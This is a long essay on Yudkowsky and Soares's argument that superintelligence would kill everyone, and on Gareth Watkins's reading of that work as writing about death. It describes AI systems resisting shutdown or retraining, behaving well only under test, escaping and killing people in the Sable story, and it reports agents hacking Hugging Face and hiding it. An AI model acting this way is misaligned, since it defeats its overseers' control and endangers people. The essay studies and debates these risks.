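# Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI extinction, and the reading of his work as writing about death

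## Who Yudkowsky is and what the dispute is about

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, is an American writer and AI researcher who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms every human, and humanity collectively, at nearly all mental tasks, and nobody has built one. Yudkowsky has been making his case for about twenty years, at greatest length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with his colleague Nate Soares. Six weeks after the book came out, the essayist Gareth Watkins argued in *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (New Statesman, 2025) that Yudkowsky's real subject all that time had been death. Other writers have since read the fear of AI in similar ways, while some reviewers of the book hold that an author's state of mind has no bearing on whether a machine will kill anyone.

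### Life and work

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and left school for good after the eighth grade because of chronic health problems. Kevin Roose, who interviewed him several times for a September 2025 New York Times profile (reprinted in India as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*), describes a teenager who read a lot of science fiction, taught himself computer science and became involved online with a group of futurists known as the Extropians.

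Two ideas from that world matter here. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. The Singularity, a name popularised by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that no one can forecast what comes next. Someone who holds both ideas has an obvious reason to want superintelligence soon, since a mind much better than ours might be able to end death. Yudkowsky's circle was therefore already concerned with death before anyone read his work as being about it.

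In 2000 Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. MIRI gives its founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", roughly the opposite of its current one. That goal suited Yudkowsky, who had declared in 1998, according to an essay in the religion magazine ARC, that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. Between 2000 and 2003, by MIRI's account, he came to think that a smarter-than-human AI would not share human values unless somebody found a way to make it do so. Researchers now call this problem alignment, meaning making an AI pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky's early name for the goal was "friendly AI".

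MIRI spent most of the next two decades on that problem, much of it on foundational mathematics. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their research, or anyone's, would succeed in time. In 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy called "death with dignity", which some readers took for an April Fools' joke. From 2023 the institute put much of its effort into warning politicians and the public. It now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

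Yudkowsky has also made a career of teaching people to reason. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of essays on probability, bias, morality and the mind, first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009. The rationalist community grew around the essays and the forum. Its members try to improve themselves through rigorous reasoning, and Roose notes that some people would call the movement a religion. Many members joined after reading *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel that Yudkowsky serialised between 2010 and 2015, in which a scientifically educated Harry takes on the wizarding world with argument and experiment. By Watkins's count, it is 661,619 words long. Roose still regularly meets employees of leading AI companies who admit, a little sheepishly, that the book inspired their choice of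 career.

His influence on those companies has been odd. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a London start-up, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became its first major backer. Google bought DeepMind four years later. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Yet Yudkowsky would like to see both laboratories shut down. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* compared him to a figure from Greek tragedy because he set out to build the machine, then began warning people about it, and found that his warnings made it sound worth building.

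### The book

Nate Soares, ten years younger than Yudkowsky, left Google in 2014 to join MIRI and is now its president. He told Roose that Yudkowsky wrote "300% of the book" and that he himself wrote "another negative 200%".

Little, Brown published the book on 16 September 2025. Its central claim, the extinction claim for short, is that if anyone anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die, because engineers cannot choose the goals such a system ends up with and it would have no reason to leave people alive. The claim is conditional and gives no date for when this would happen. Yudkowsky once confidently predicted when superhuman AI would arrive, but he now refuses to, and he told Roose that people trade probabilities of doom the way they used to trade star signs. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino,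 2026) reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has under ten years left, and that he stopped paying into his pension long ago. Others at MIRI share the two men's view. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction written for the institute separately from the book, calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with today's understanding.

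This is an extreme position even among people who worry about AI, and a reader can think it badly wrong and still think the danger serious. Yudkowsky told Roose at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him. Roose himself puts the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind at between 5% and 10%. The psychologist Steven Pinker reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that the blogger Scott Alexander, who is close to Yudkowsky in outlook, has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. When the research project AI Impacts surveyed nearly 3,000 AI experts in late 2023, their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%.

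The book sold well from the start, entering the New York Times bestseller lists, and the New Yorker and the Guardian both named it among the best books of the year. Critics were divided. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, objected mainly to the authors' company, comparing the book to an evening with "the most annoying students you met in college" on mushrooms. Adam Becker, in the Atlantic, thought the authors were earnest and not grifters, but rejected their reasoning as simply wrong. In The Spectator, *The end is nigh* found the argument urgent but "not well developed", while Paul Wood wanted readers to consider it while they still could. *More Was Possible*, Collier's harsh review in the effective altruist magazine Asterisk, which is close to the authors' own circle, judged the book "significantly less coherent" than their earlier work.

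Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, was also unconvinced, but because he could see no way to disprove the thesis. He suspected that this was part of what annoyed people. He did think the authors had identified a real problem, which is that companies grow their models more than they build them and do not understand what they have grown.

A few reviewers were already writing about the authors' psychology. Grace Byron, in the Washington Post, thought the book felt like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". They now have wide attention. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, list admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon and recall that a congressman held the book up in the chambers of Congress. Two events also drew attention to their warnings. In July 2026 a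 swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in many cases tried to conceal it. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gioino writes that Soares's warnings have had a wider audience since.

### Three claims that need separating

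Yudkowsky at first resisted Roose's profile, because he thinks rational people should care about ideas and not personalities. Watkins's essay deals very largely in personality. Whether that is a fair way to treat a man who has announced the end of the world depends on what the essay is supposed to establish, and readers easily run together three things it might:

- Interpretation: Yudkowsky's writing on AI expresses a preoccupation with death.
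- Biography: this preoccupation caused him to believe the extinction claim.
- Debunking: because the belief came about in that way, it is unfounded.

The interpretation is a claim about texts, so one checks it by reading them. A mild version says that death is one of Yudkowsky's great themes. This is hard to deny of an author with "Everyone Dies" on his cover, and for the same reason it tells us little. The bold version is that death is his actual subject and AI is a stand-in for it. Watkins means the bold version, and writes that Yudkowsky "was never writing about" whether AI will kill us all.

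The biographical claim is causal, so it implies that Yudkowsky would not have come to think superintelligence lethal if he had minded death less. His texts alone are not enough to establish this. The influence could run the other way, since a man who has concluded on separate grounds that everyone he knows is about to die will naturally write a lot about death. Hatred of death also gives a young transhumanist a good reason to work on superintelligence, but it less obviously gives him a reason to conclude that superintelligence will kill him.

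A debunking argument holds that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused it. The argument must do more than identify fear of death as the cause of Yudkowsky's belief. It also needs something like the premises that this fear would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true, and that nothing else supports it. A successful argument would show that Yudkowsky has no good grounds for the extinction claim, but the claim could still be true.

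A reader can correctly identify the personal meaning of a warning and the events behind it without giving anyone a reason to dismiss it. Suppose a girl's father drowns when a dam bursts. She grows up to inspect dams, and one spring she reports that the dam above a town is giving way. A reader notices that her reports dwell on drowning much more than an engineer's reports need to, and says she is really writing about her father. He is right, and he may also be right that she would never have worked on dams without the accident. But she has measured the water seeping through the wall, the measurements are sound, and the town ought to move. If she had measured nothing, the townspeople would have good reason to stay, but the reason would be the missing measurements. Her grief would only explain why she raised the alarm without them.

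The comparison favors Yudkowsky too much in one way. Nobody can measure a superintelligence that does not exist, so his readers have to weigh an argument about a future machine. Most of them lack the training to check it, so they rely partly on their trust in the person making it. Facts about Yudkowsky therefore deserve some weight, though how much depends on how far anyone can test the argument without relying on him.

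Watkins asserts the interpretation and comes close to asserting the biographical claim when he ends on Yudkowsky's "overwhelming fear that he may one day not be". He says he cannot tell whether the extinction claim is true, but he also tells readers not to take Yudkowsky seriously, which invites the debunking conclusion without arguing for it. Rensin, in *We Want AI to Kill Us All* (2026), thinks that AI will probably not kill us but that we want it to, and he uses Freud's theories of suicide to explain the wish. Kelsey Piper, by contrast, says in her review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. David Shariatmadari's Guardian review, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), reminds readers that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010,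 but allows that a man can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Many people reject the extinction claim without appealing to psychology. Becker and Albergotti do so in their reviews, as does Pinker, who has been sceptical of such scenarios in print since 2018 and returned to the subject in November 2026 in a long reply to Alexander.

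## Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion near the front of the book. If any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They mean this literally. Their case for it comes to six premises:

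1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world and steer it, and machines can become far better at both than people are.
2. Engineers grow modern AI by training it and do not design it, so nobody chooses its goals.
3. Training a system to produce one result leaves it wanting things that only loosely match that result.
4. Almost anything it might want is easier to get with more resources and with nobody in the way, and being clever will not give it kinder wants.
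5. In a conflict with such a system, humans would lose.
6. Humanity has one chance to get this right, because nobody survives the first failure to learn from it.

The condition about current techniques makes the claim narrower than the title suggests. The claim doesn't cover today's chatbots or narrow tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It also doesn't cover a superintelligence whose makers understood minds well enough to choose its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out such a machine, but they think nobody is close to knowing how to build one.

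The warning would still apply to a more careful company, a government laboratory, or a better version of the same training methods. The authors don't specify how different a technique would have to be for the warning to no longer apply. Judging by the rest of the argument, they care most about whether engineers could understand and choose what the system wants.

### Predicting and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as two skills, prediction and steering. A driver on the way to buy groceries predicts where each street leads and steers towards the shop. Someone better at both can reach more places, including places other people are trying to keep her out of. This definition of intelligence doesn't require consciousness or wisdom, so a machine could be very intelligent without any inner life.

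Yudkowsky and Soares think humans' remaining advantage over machines is generality. An octopus may be better at controlling eight arms, but humans can predict and steer events in many more kinds of situation. In the book, they judged that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, knew more than any single person but was still "shallow" compared with a twelve-year-old. Models have improved a lot since, but the premise requires only that physics allows a machine to out-think a brain and that people keep trying to build one.

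They also think the last stretch could go quickly. An AI that was good enough at AI research could build a better AI, which could then build an even better one. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. It would eventually run into physical limits, but they point out that a supernova does too, and it still gets hot enough to vaporise nearby planets.

### How engineers grow an AI

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers start out random. 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, illustrates this with a small network for reading handwritten digits, which produces meaningless output when shown a picture of a 3 before training. Engineers therefore need a way to score how badly the model did and a way to make it do slightly better.

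The score is called the loss. Given the words "the capital of France is", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. If it gave "Paris" 2%, the loss is about 3.9. If it gave "Paris" 60%, the loss is about 0.5. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether raising it a little would raise or lower the loss, and moves it in the direction that helps:

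new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

A company repeats this tiny step over an enormous amount of text until the model predicts text well. The company then trains the model further on tasks and conversations, rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly.

Manning's textbook chapter *How does GPT Learn?* cautions that "learning" is a misleading word for this, because it is only mechanical adjustment to reduce a number. That number must also be computable and change smoothly, so engineers can't always train on the thing they care about. For instance, whether an answer is right flips between yes and no, so they use a smoother substitute like the loss above.

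No one writes down a goal for the system in this procedure. Engineers choose the data, the loss and the rewards, and the procedure produces billions of numbers that perform well on the examples. Yudkowsky and Soares compare reading those numbers to reading someone's DNA, from which an expert can tell that the person has blue eyes but not what the person will do next week. When Microsoft's chatbot tried to seduce Kevin Roose in 2023, no engineer could find the faulty line of code and delete it. Albergotti reports that Yudkowsky and Soares consider building AI this way closer to alchemy than to science.

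### Sugar and sucralose

Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" in a modest sense. Stockfish, a chess program, wants to win in that it keeps finding moves that lead to a win whatever its opponent does. They expect training to produce this sort of wanting because a system that keeps pushing towards a result gets there more often than one that gives up, and training strengthens whatever got results. They give the example of a security test in which the AI model o1 had to break into a server and retrieve hidden text. The server wasn't running, by mistake, but o1 found a way to start it so that it would return the text.

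Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to want what its makers intended. They explain why by comparing AI development to natural selection, the one process known to have produced general intelligence before. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes. Sugar provided energy, which helped children survive, so ancestors who enjoyed sweetness left more descendants. They passed on this enjoyment without needing to know anything about calories or genes. As long as the only sweet things around were foods like fruit and honey, an animal that sought sweetness also got energy.

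Then chemists made sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy, and people put it in their coffee for that reason. Nobody watching apes eat fruit a few million years ago would have predicted this. Contraception is a starker case, since it lets people satisfy a desire that exists because it led to children, while preventing pregnancy. In both cases, selection produced a desire whose satisfaction went along with reproduction in the old environment, until technology let people satisfy it in ways that don't help them reproduce.

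Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about gradient descent as about natural selection. A company trains a model to give answers that people rate as helpful, and the model ends up wanting various things that went along with high ratings during training. While the model is weak, being helpful is the best way to get those things. A superintelligence would have other ways, and its version of sucralose might not involve people at all. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what it would want, but they expect something stranger and more complicated than any example they could give, and think it "vanishingly unlikely" to match what we want.

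The analogy shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that want another, but it is harder to say how far this applies to AI. Natural selection had no way to inspect humans as they evolved and correct their tastes, whereas engineers can at least try to do this with a model, and critics emphasize this difference. Piper points out that a chatbot asked for 2+2 answers four every time, so training makes some behaviour reliable. She was unsure before reading the book whether anyone could shape an AI's wants well enough for us to survive it, and she was still unsure afterwards.

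### Why it would not leave people alone

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence with an odd goal nobody chose would not necessarily be too wise to hurt anyone, because being good at steering toward a goal doesn't limit what the goal can be. A driver's skill, for example, has no bearing on whether she needs to go to a supermarket or an emergency room. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. A superintelligence might understand human morality better than we do and still have no desire to follow it, much as people who know why evolution gave them sexual desire still use contraception.

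A second idea, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A system whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can will do better with more computers and electricity, and worse if someone switches it off, retrains it to pursue something else, or builds a rival that competes for the electricity. Much the same things would help or hinder a system with almost any other open-ended goal.

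The AI would kill people through what it does while pursuing some other goal, not out of hatred. Piper explains that it might use the oxygen in the atmosphere for something else, run operations that give off a lot of waste heat, or try to prevent anyone from building a competing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether it might keep us as workers, trading partners or pets, and answer in each case that it could find or make something that did the job better.

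The argument depends on the system having goals beyond the task it is given. A machine with no goal beyond answering questions would have no use for our oxygen. Piper thinks the book relies on an unstated premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it long-term goals of its own. She thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this premise. She writes that people imagine we will build a much better ChatGPT, and that few imagine we will build a hostile machine and then outwit it. But she notes that companies already sell agents, which act in the world without waiting for each instruction, and that nobody is restricting these companies to systems that only answer questions.

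### Losing, and losing only once

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity facing a superintelligence would be like a beginner playing chess against Stockfish. The beginner can't say which move will beat him, but he can be quite sure that he will lose. They also compare it to an army from the 1800s facing a modern one. Piper prefers a comparison with her own children. A five-year-old who denies touching the superglue doesn't realise that the glue on his hands proves he did, and most plans for containing a superintelligence remind her of a kindergarten class planning a cookie raid. She doubts that we would stick to a good plan even if we had one, since people already paste in long stretches of AI output and run it on their own computers unsupervised. Lacking a body wouldn't hold an AI back much either, because it could pay people to do things, and some of today's agents have already talked people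 into giving them a lot of money.

Engineers usually get good at something by failing at it first. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superintelligence, which they compare to a space probe that nobody can repair after launch. People can and do experiment on weaker AIs beforehand, but tests of a system too weak to overpower its makers can't reveal what it would do if it were strong enough, and a clever system would have a reason to behave well in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any scheme for getting a second chance would itself have to work the first time. They also object to OpenAI's plan to have AI solve the alignment problem, because they think an AI capable of solving it would already be dangerous.

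The dispute between Yudkowsky and other people who worry about AI is mostly about this part of the argument. Many of them want to study AI as it becomes more powerful and regulate it if the evidence gets worse. Yudkowsky and Soares think the evidence is already bad enough and that people will explain away whatever comes next, as they did with leaded petrol. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* responds by pointing to predicted catastrophes that never happened, from Malthus's population collapse to Y2K. Waiting makes no sense if a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but if progress is gradual, researchers will have time to learn from increasingly strong warnings. Piper thinks the overnight scenario is the weakest part of the book.

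### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, set in the very near future. Many copies of Sable run at once and work together, and it comes to reason in an artificial language instead of English. It escapes and starts to gather resources. It tries many things, some of which fail, and nobody sees enough to organise a response. Eventually it designs and releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers. People turn to AI for the cures, as Sable knew they would. It makes itself vastly more intelligent only after humans have permanently lost control, and soon afterwards the Earth goes dark.

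Yudkowsky and Soares tell this story to show readers who can't picture how a computer program could kill everyone that there is at least one way, not to forecast what will happen. They keep making things harder for Sable so that the outcome doesn't look like luck. Stories are a risky way to argue, because every added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to happen, and a reader who finds the virus silly may reject the argument too. Scott Alexander worried that this one sounded like science fiction. The story also assumes that Sable's wants conflict with ours and that it has no rival of similar ability, so it illustrates how humans might lose but gives no additional reason to think that the conflict would arise.

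### From the 2008 paper to the book

Yudkowsky made much of this argument before the technology it now describes existed. He set out an early version in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a 2008 book about global catastrophes. His best-known sentence on the subject appears there. It begins "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you" and adds that you are made of atoms it can use for something else. The chapter also contains the idea that you don't get what you train for, which he illustrated with a story, probably apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks in them happened to have been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise clouds. At the time, Yudkowsky still thought AI might rescue people from other dangers, hence the word "Positive" in the title,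 and he wanted researchers to solve the problem more than he wanted governments to ban the work.

By June 2022, when he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on LessWrong, Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to solve alignment. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The post came two months after "death with dignity", which Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, dates to 1 April. It has 43 numbered points, many of them about why alignment has to work on the first critical try and why the known methods won't work. Yudkowsky insisted that he was not demanding perfect safety. He would accept a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people if someone could get an AI to do a job big enough to protect the world.

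He wrote for a much larger public the following year. In March 2023 a group of researchers and executives published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their most powerful training runs for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, which TIME published a week later, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries, though he wrote that he might allow one for AIs trained solely on problems in biology. He also said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Many of those who responded most loudly accused him of calling for violence, while his defenders replied that states ultimately enforce every treaty by force.

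The premises changed little over these seventeen years, though the account of training became much more important once companies were growing the leading systems that way. How hopeful he was and what he asked for changed a great deal. Collier criticizes both authors for keeping the same premises, calling them "persistently unable to update their priors".

### How sure he is

Yudkowsky dislikes giving probabilities, but he once told Roose that the chance of superintelligence killing everyone was 99.5%. This is a stronger claim than the book's thesis, which is that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence by something like current methods. The overall chance is the chance that somebody builds it that way, multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if they do. For the product to reach 99.5%, both chances have to be at least that high, so Yudkowsky must have been almost certain, when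 he said it, that nobody would stop the companies in time.

The book makes a strong claim only about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) highlights the book's phrase for this prediction, an "easy call". Yudkowsky and Soares say they can't predict when superintelligence will come or what the headlines will look like in two years, but that its effect on us is easy to predict, like losing a chess game to Stockfish. A reader can agree with them and still expect to live. Piper more or less does. She accepts that everyone would die if a company built superintelligence, but bets that the current projects won't manage it.

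Someone who gave each of the argument's six premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all six together a 53% chance. To be 99% sure of all six, she would need to be about 99.8% sure of each. Yudkowsky has long objected to this sort of arithmetic, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who break an event into stages tend to give each stage a middling probability, without noticing how much likelier the later stages become once the earlier ones have happened. He says they also forget that there may be other routes to the same result. This is a fair warning about how people use the method, but it doesn't show that the probability of each premise is close to 100%. The premise about loosely matching wants, in particular, rests heavily on one analogy.

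### The treaty

Justifying a ban takes much less certainty than Yudkowsky has. He thinks that if a plane has a 50-50 chance of crashing, you should ground it before the engineers run their tests. When Roose asked him about the cures and tutors that a ban would delay, he agreed that AI could be useful for both. "Is that worth exterminating all life on Earth? No," he said, The New York Times reported.

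Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty modelled on those that limit nuclear weapons. Governments would gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs into places where inspectors from several countries could watch it. Nobody knows how much computing power is too much, so the limit would be very low. Owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring would be a crime, and so would publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. They ask each country's leaders to say openly that they would join a treaty, not to stop alone.

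If a country outside the treaty started building a large data centre, the members would tell it that they were frightened and invite it to join on equal terms. If it went ahead, they would destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike. They would do so even if the country threatened to respond with nuclear weapons, because "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

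In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, Soares rejects the suggestion that people who fear superintelligence should hide this fear and talk about job losses or bioterrorism instead. He argues that people notice when someone hides his real concern, and that a law against deepfakes would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. He recalls a dinner at which guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI. An elected official replied that he was more worried about a self-improving AI that would wipe us out, and that someone could create one within three years.

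The supplement also quotes an endorsement from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He is sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction but thinks the proposed guardrails deserve serious consideration. Piper calls it outrageous that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, but she doubts the world will give up the promised wealth without proof of the danger.

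### The case in September 2026

A year after their book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in two places. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) kept the condition about current techniques but called everyone's death "the most likely outcome", where the book had said that everyone will die. Taken literally, the new wording means only that this outcome is likelier than any other. Soares may have been writing for newcomers, since he described "at least a 10% chance of human extinction" as a slightly weaker version of his view and said that this version had gone mainstream among AI researchers. A few weeks later, Gioino reported that Soares put the odds of humanity lasting another ten years at worse than even. Those odds also take into account the chance that someone builds superintelligence in that time, so he evidently doesn't expect a treaty soon.

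On 16 September, the day after Soares's essay appeared, Yudkowsky and colleagues marked the book's anniversary with "One Year Closer", a review of the year. It lists the spread of agents that can do hours of programming work, the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model, which they say can hack as well as a nation-state, and the OpenAI agents that got loose over the summer. They also gave away a thousand copies of the e-book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

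## Gareth Watkins's reading of Yudkowsky as a writer on death

Watkins gives the extinction argument only a few sentences in his New Statesman essay. He reads Yudkowsky as a critic reads a novelist, looking for one theme in the autobiography, the blog posts, the Harry Potter novel and the book with Soares. Much of the essay is abuse. Watkins calls the rationalist community "an often racist cult" and Sam Altman a fraud, and he credits the musician Grimes, who endorsed the book, with only one good album. But the essay also contains an argument, which can be made stronger than Watkins made it.

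### From science fiction to death

Watkins begins his argument by classing Yudkowsky's book as science fiction as much as polemic. He thinks its best chapters are the three that tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes and kills everyone. Science fiction, he writes, is "never about predicting the future so much as critiquing the present". Readers don't think less of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* because the real 1984 turned out differently. If Yudkowsky's book is also science fiction, readers should ask what he finds wrong with the world already, rather than whether an AI like Sable will arrive.

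Watkins finds the complaint that "people die, therefore the world is not good" throughout Yudkowsky's work. He points to Yudkowsky's belief that a digital copy of your brain would be you, so you could live forever through it. He quotes a description of Yudkowsky's collected essays as ending with a godlike AI that "reincarnates a perfect simulation of you to live forever". He also quotes the eulogy Yudkowsky wrote for his brother in 2004.

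Yudkowsky tries to make the AI radically inhuman, but Watkins finds it familiar because it wants to keep existing and to get as much as it can of whatever it values. Watkins calls it "God as the biggest and most powerful superhero". He concludes that Yudkowsky was writing "about and against death" and never about whether AI will kill us.

The rule about science fiction is too strong. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel both to warn about what physicists might build and to comment on his own time. The story is also not the main part of this book. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the arguments before the story "are what ultimately carry the case".

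Watkins might reply that Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him about fiction, since *Resources for Part II* says that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction". They mean only that they can't foresee the route to extinction. They would have liked to write ten or a hundred stories, and they sketch a few alternatives. In one, language models stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, progress is gradual and mostly fine until, on an ordinary day, the machines become able to take over. They set Sable's story in the near future because that is easier to write. The extinction argument does not depend on the three chapters of fiction, whether a reader likes them as much as Watkins did or agrees with the reviewer in The Spectator who called them "third-rate sci-fi".

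Watkins has better evidence in his account of Yudkowsky's career, which he divides into three stages. The young Yudkowsky was ecstatic about superhuman intelligence. Later he thought it dangerous but possible to align, and now he expects it to kill everyone. He no longer sees AI as a rescuer, but he still sees death as the enemy, as he did at the start. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that he cares more about death than about AI. This version of the argument doesn't depend on a theory of science fiction, and it explains how he could write about AI first with so much hope and then with so much dread.

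It strongly supports the mild interpretation, that death is one of Yudkowsky's great themes. It gives weaker support to the bold one, that AI is only a stand-in for death, because AI was also present at every stage. If superintelligence had interested Yudkowsky only as a cure for death, he could have turned to ageing research once he stopped expecting a cure from it. He had lost that hope by 2022 but has kept writing about AI.

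Watkins also says that Yudkowsky values life mainly as "a means of keeping score". He is referring to the idea that 10^87 digital minds might one day exist, so that preventing that future would be like killing them. But his example comes from Scott Alexander, who calculated that 54 billion future lives were being lost because the journalist Kelsey Piper was not taking a stimulant for her ADHD. Alexander's calculation is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky feels about life. Watkins's claim is also hard to reconcile with the eulogy, which Watkins himself finds moving.

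### Kermode on endings

Watkins connects the end of the world with the end of one man's life by using the English critic Frank Kermode, who asked in *The Sense of an Ending* (1967) why people tell stories in which history ends. Kermode's answer was that we always live in the middle of history, which began long before we were born and will continue after we die. We never see it whole, so we invent an ending to give it a shape. His example is a clock, which repeats the same noise, though we hear "tick" and then "tock", as if each pair had a beginning and an end.

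As Watkins uses the idea, an apocalypse lets people imagine that history has the same structure as a life. If the coming collapse is only one more in an endless series, he writes, "then when we die we die for nothing". Someone who expects the final collapse can see their own life as part of a story's plot. Watkins prefers modernist novels that don't offer this comfort, including *Finnegans Wake* and Samuel Beckett's *How It Is*. He asserts, without giving evidence, that neither Yudkowsky nor the people Yudkowsky inspired have read them.

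Watkins's argument needs something like this, because Yudkowsky's hatred of death doesn't by itself explain why he would write a book about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares's defense of their forecast even looks a little like what Kermode described, since they are sure of the ending and vague about the middle. But many sound predictions have that form. An actuary in 1900 couldn't have said what would kill a particular newborn, but could have confidently predicted that the child would be dead by 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares also know how stories affect readers. They expect the real future to be messy, because real events needn't have "narrative cohesion", and they describe their own story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

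Kermode was describing a habit that he thought everybody had, so it can't explain why Yudkowsky in particular expects the world to end. It would apply just as well to someone who warned about nuclear war. The ending Yudkowsky predicts also offers little comfort, because a machine takes the planet apart for reasons that have nothing to do with us, and nobody is left for whom the story could make sense.

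A defender of Watkins could say that the comfort comes before the end, because people who see it coming get to live at the most important moment in history. That may well be part of the appeal for some of Yudkowsky's followers. To show that it motivated Yudkowsky himself, Watkins would need biographical evidence, which a general theory of fiction can't provide.

### Weil on accepting death

Watkins uses Simone Weil, a French philosopher and mystic who died in 1943, to show what serious thought about God and death looks like. He first lists what she and Yudkowsky have in common. Both wrote compulsively, both were Jewish and arrived at their own idea of God, and each had a brother who mattered enormously to them.

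As Watkins explains it, Weil's God withdrew from the universe to leave room for other things to exist, a self-emptying that theologians call kenosis. Humility, not power, is the essence of this God. A person approaches God by giving up the self in turn, which Weil called decreation, and accepting death is its fullest form. Watkins sees a faint version of this in the film *Her*, in which AI assistants merge into a single superintelligence and then leave so that humans can get on with being human.

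Yudkowsky's AI looks greedy compared with Weil's God, because it wants to preserve itself and turn everything into what it likes. By Watkins's account, Yudkowsky can't bear the thought of ceasing to exist either, so the AI resembles him. Watkins never quite says this, but he discusses the two closely enough together for a reader to see the resemblance, and it is the most interesting idea in the essay. If it held up, it would support the bold interpretation by explaining a feature of the AI through a feature of its author.

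A reader can find death throughout Yudkowsky's work without comparing him to anyone, so Watkins's interpretation doesn't depend on Weil. Watkins needs her for his other verdict, that Yudkowsky is not a serious person, because he has to say what a serious person would do instead.

Weil is a strange choice for this dispute, because she asked people to accept their own deaths, while Yudkowsky and Soares object to a company killing everybody, including people who haven't accepted death. Watkins admires Weil for fighting in the Spanish Civil War and the French resistance, so he can't think that her humility required her to stand by while others died. A follower of Weil could accept their own death and still support the treaty.

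Watkins also doesn't mention the end of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which quotes a 1948 essay by C. S. Lewis about living under the threat of nuclear war. If the bomb is coming, Lewis wrote, "let that bomb when it comes find us doing sensible and human things". This attitude is very different from decreation, since Yudkowsky and Soares spend the preceding chapters trying to prevent human extinction, but it also differs from the "overwhelming fear" that Watkins finds in Yudkowsky.

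### What Watkins leaves open

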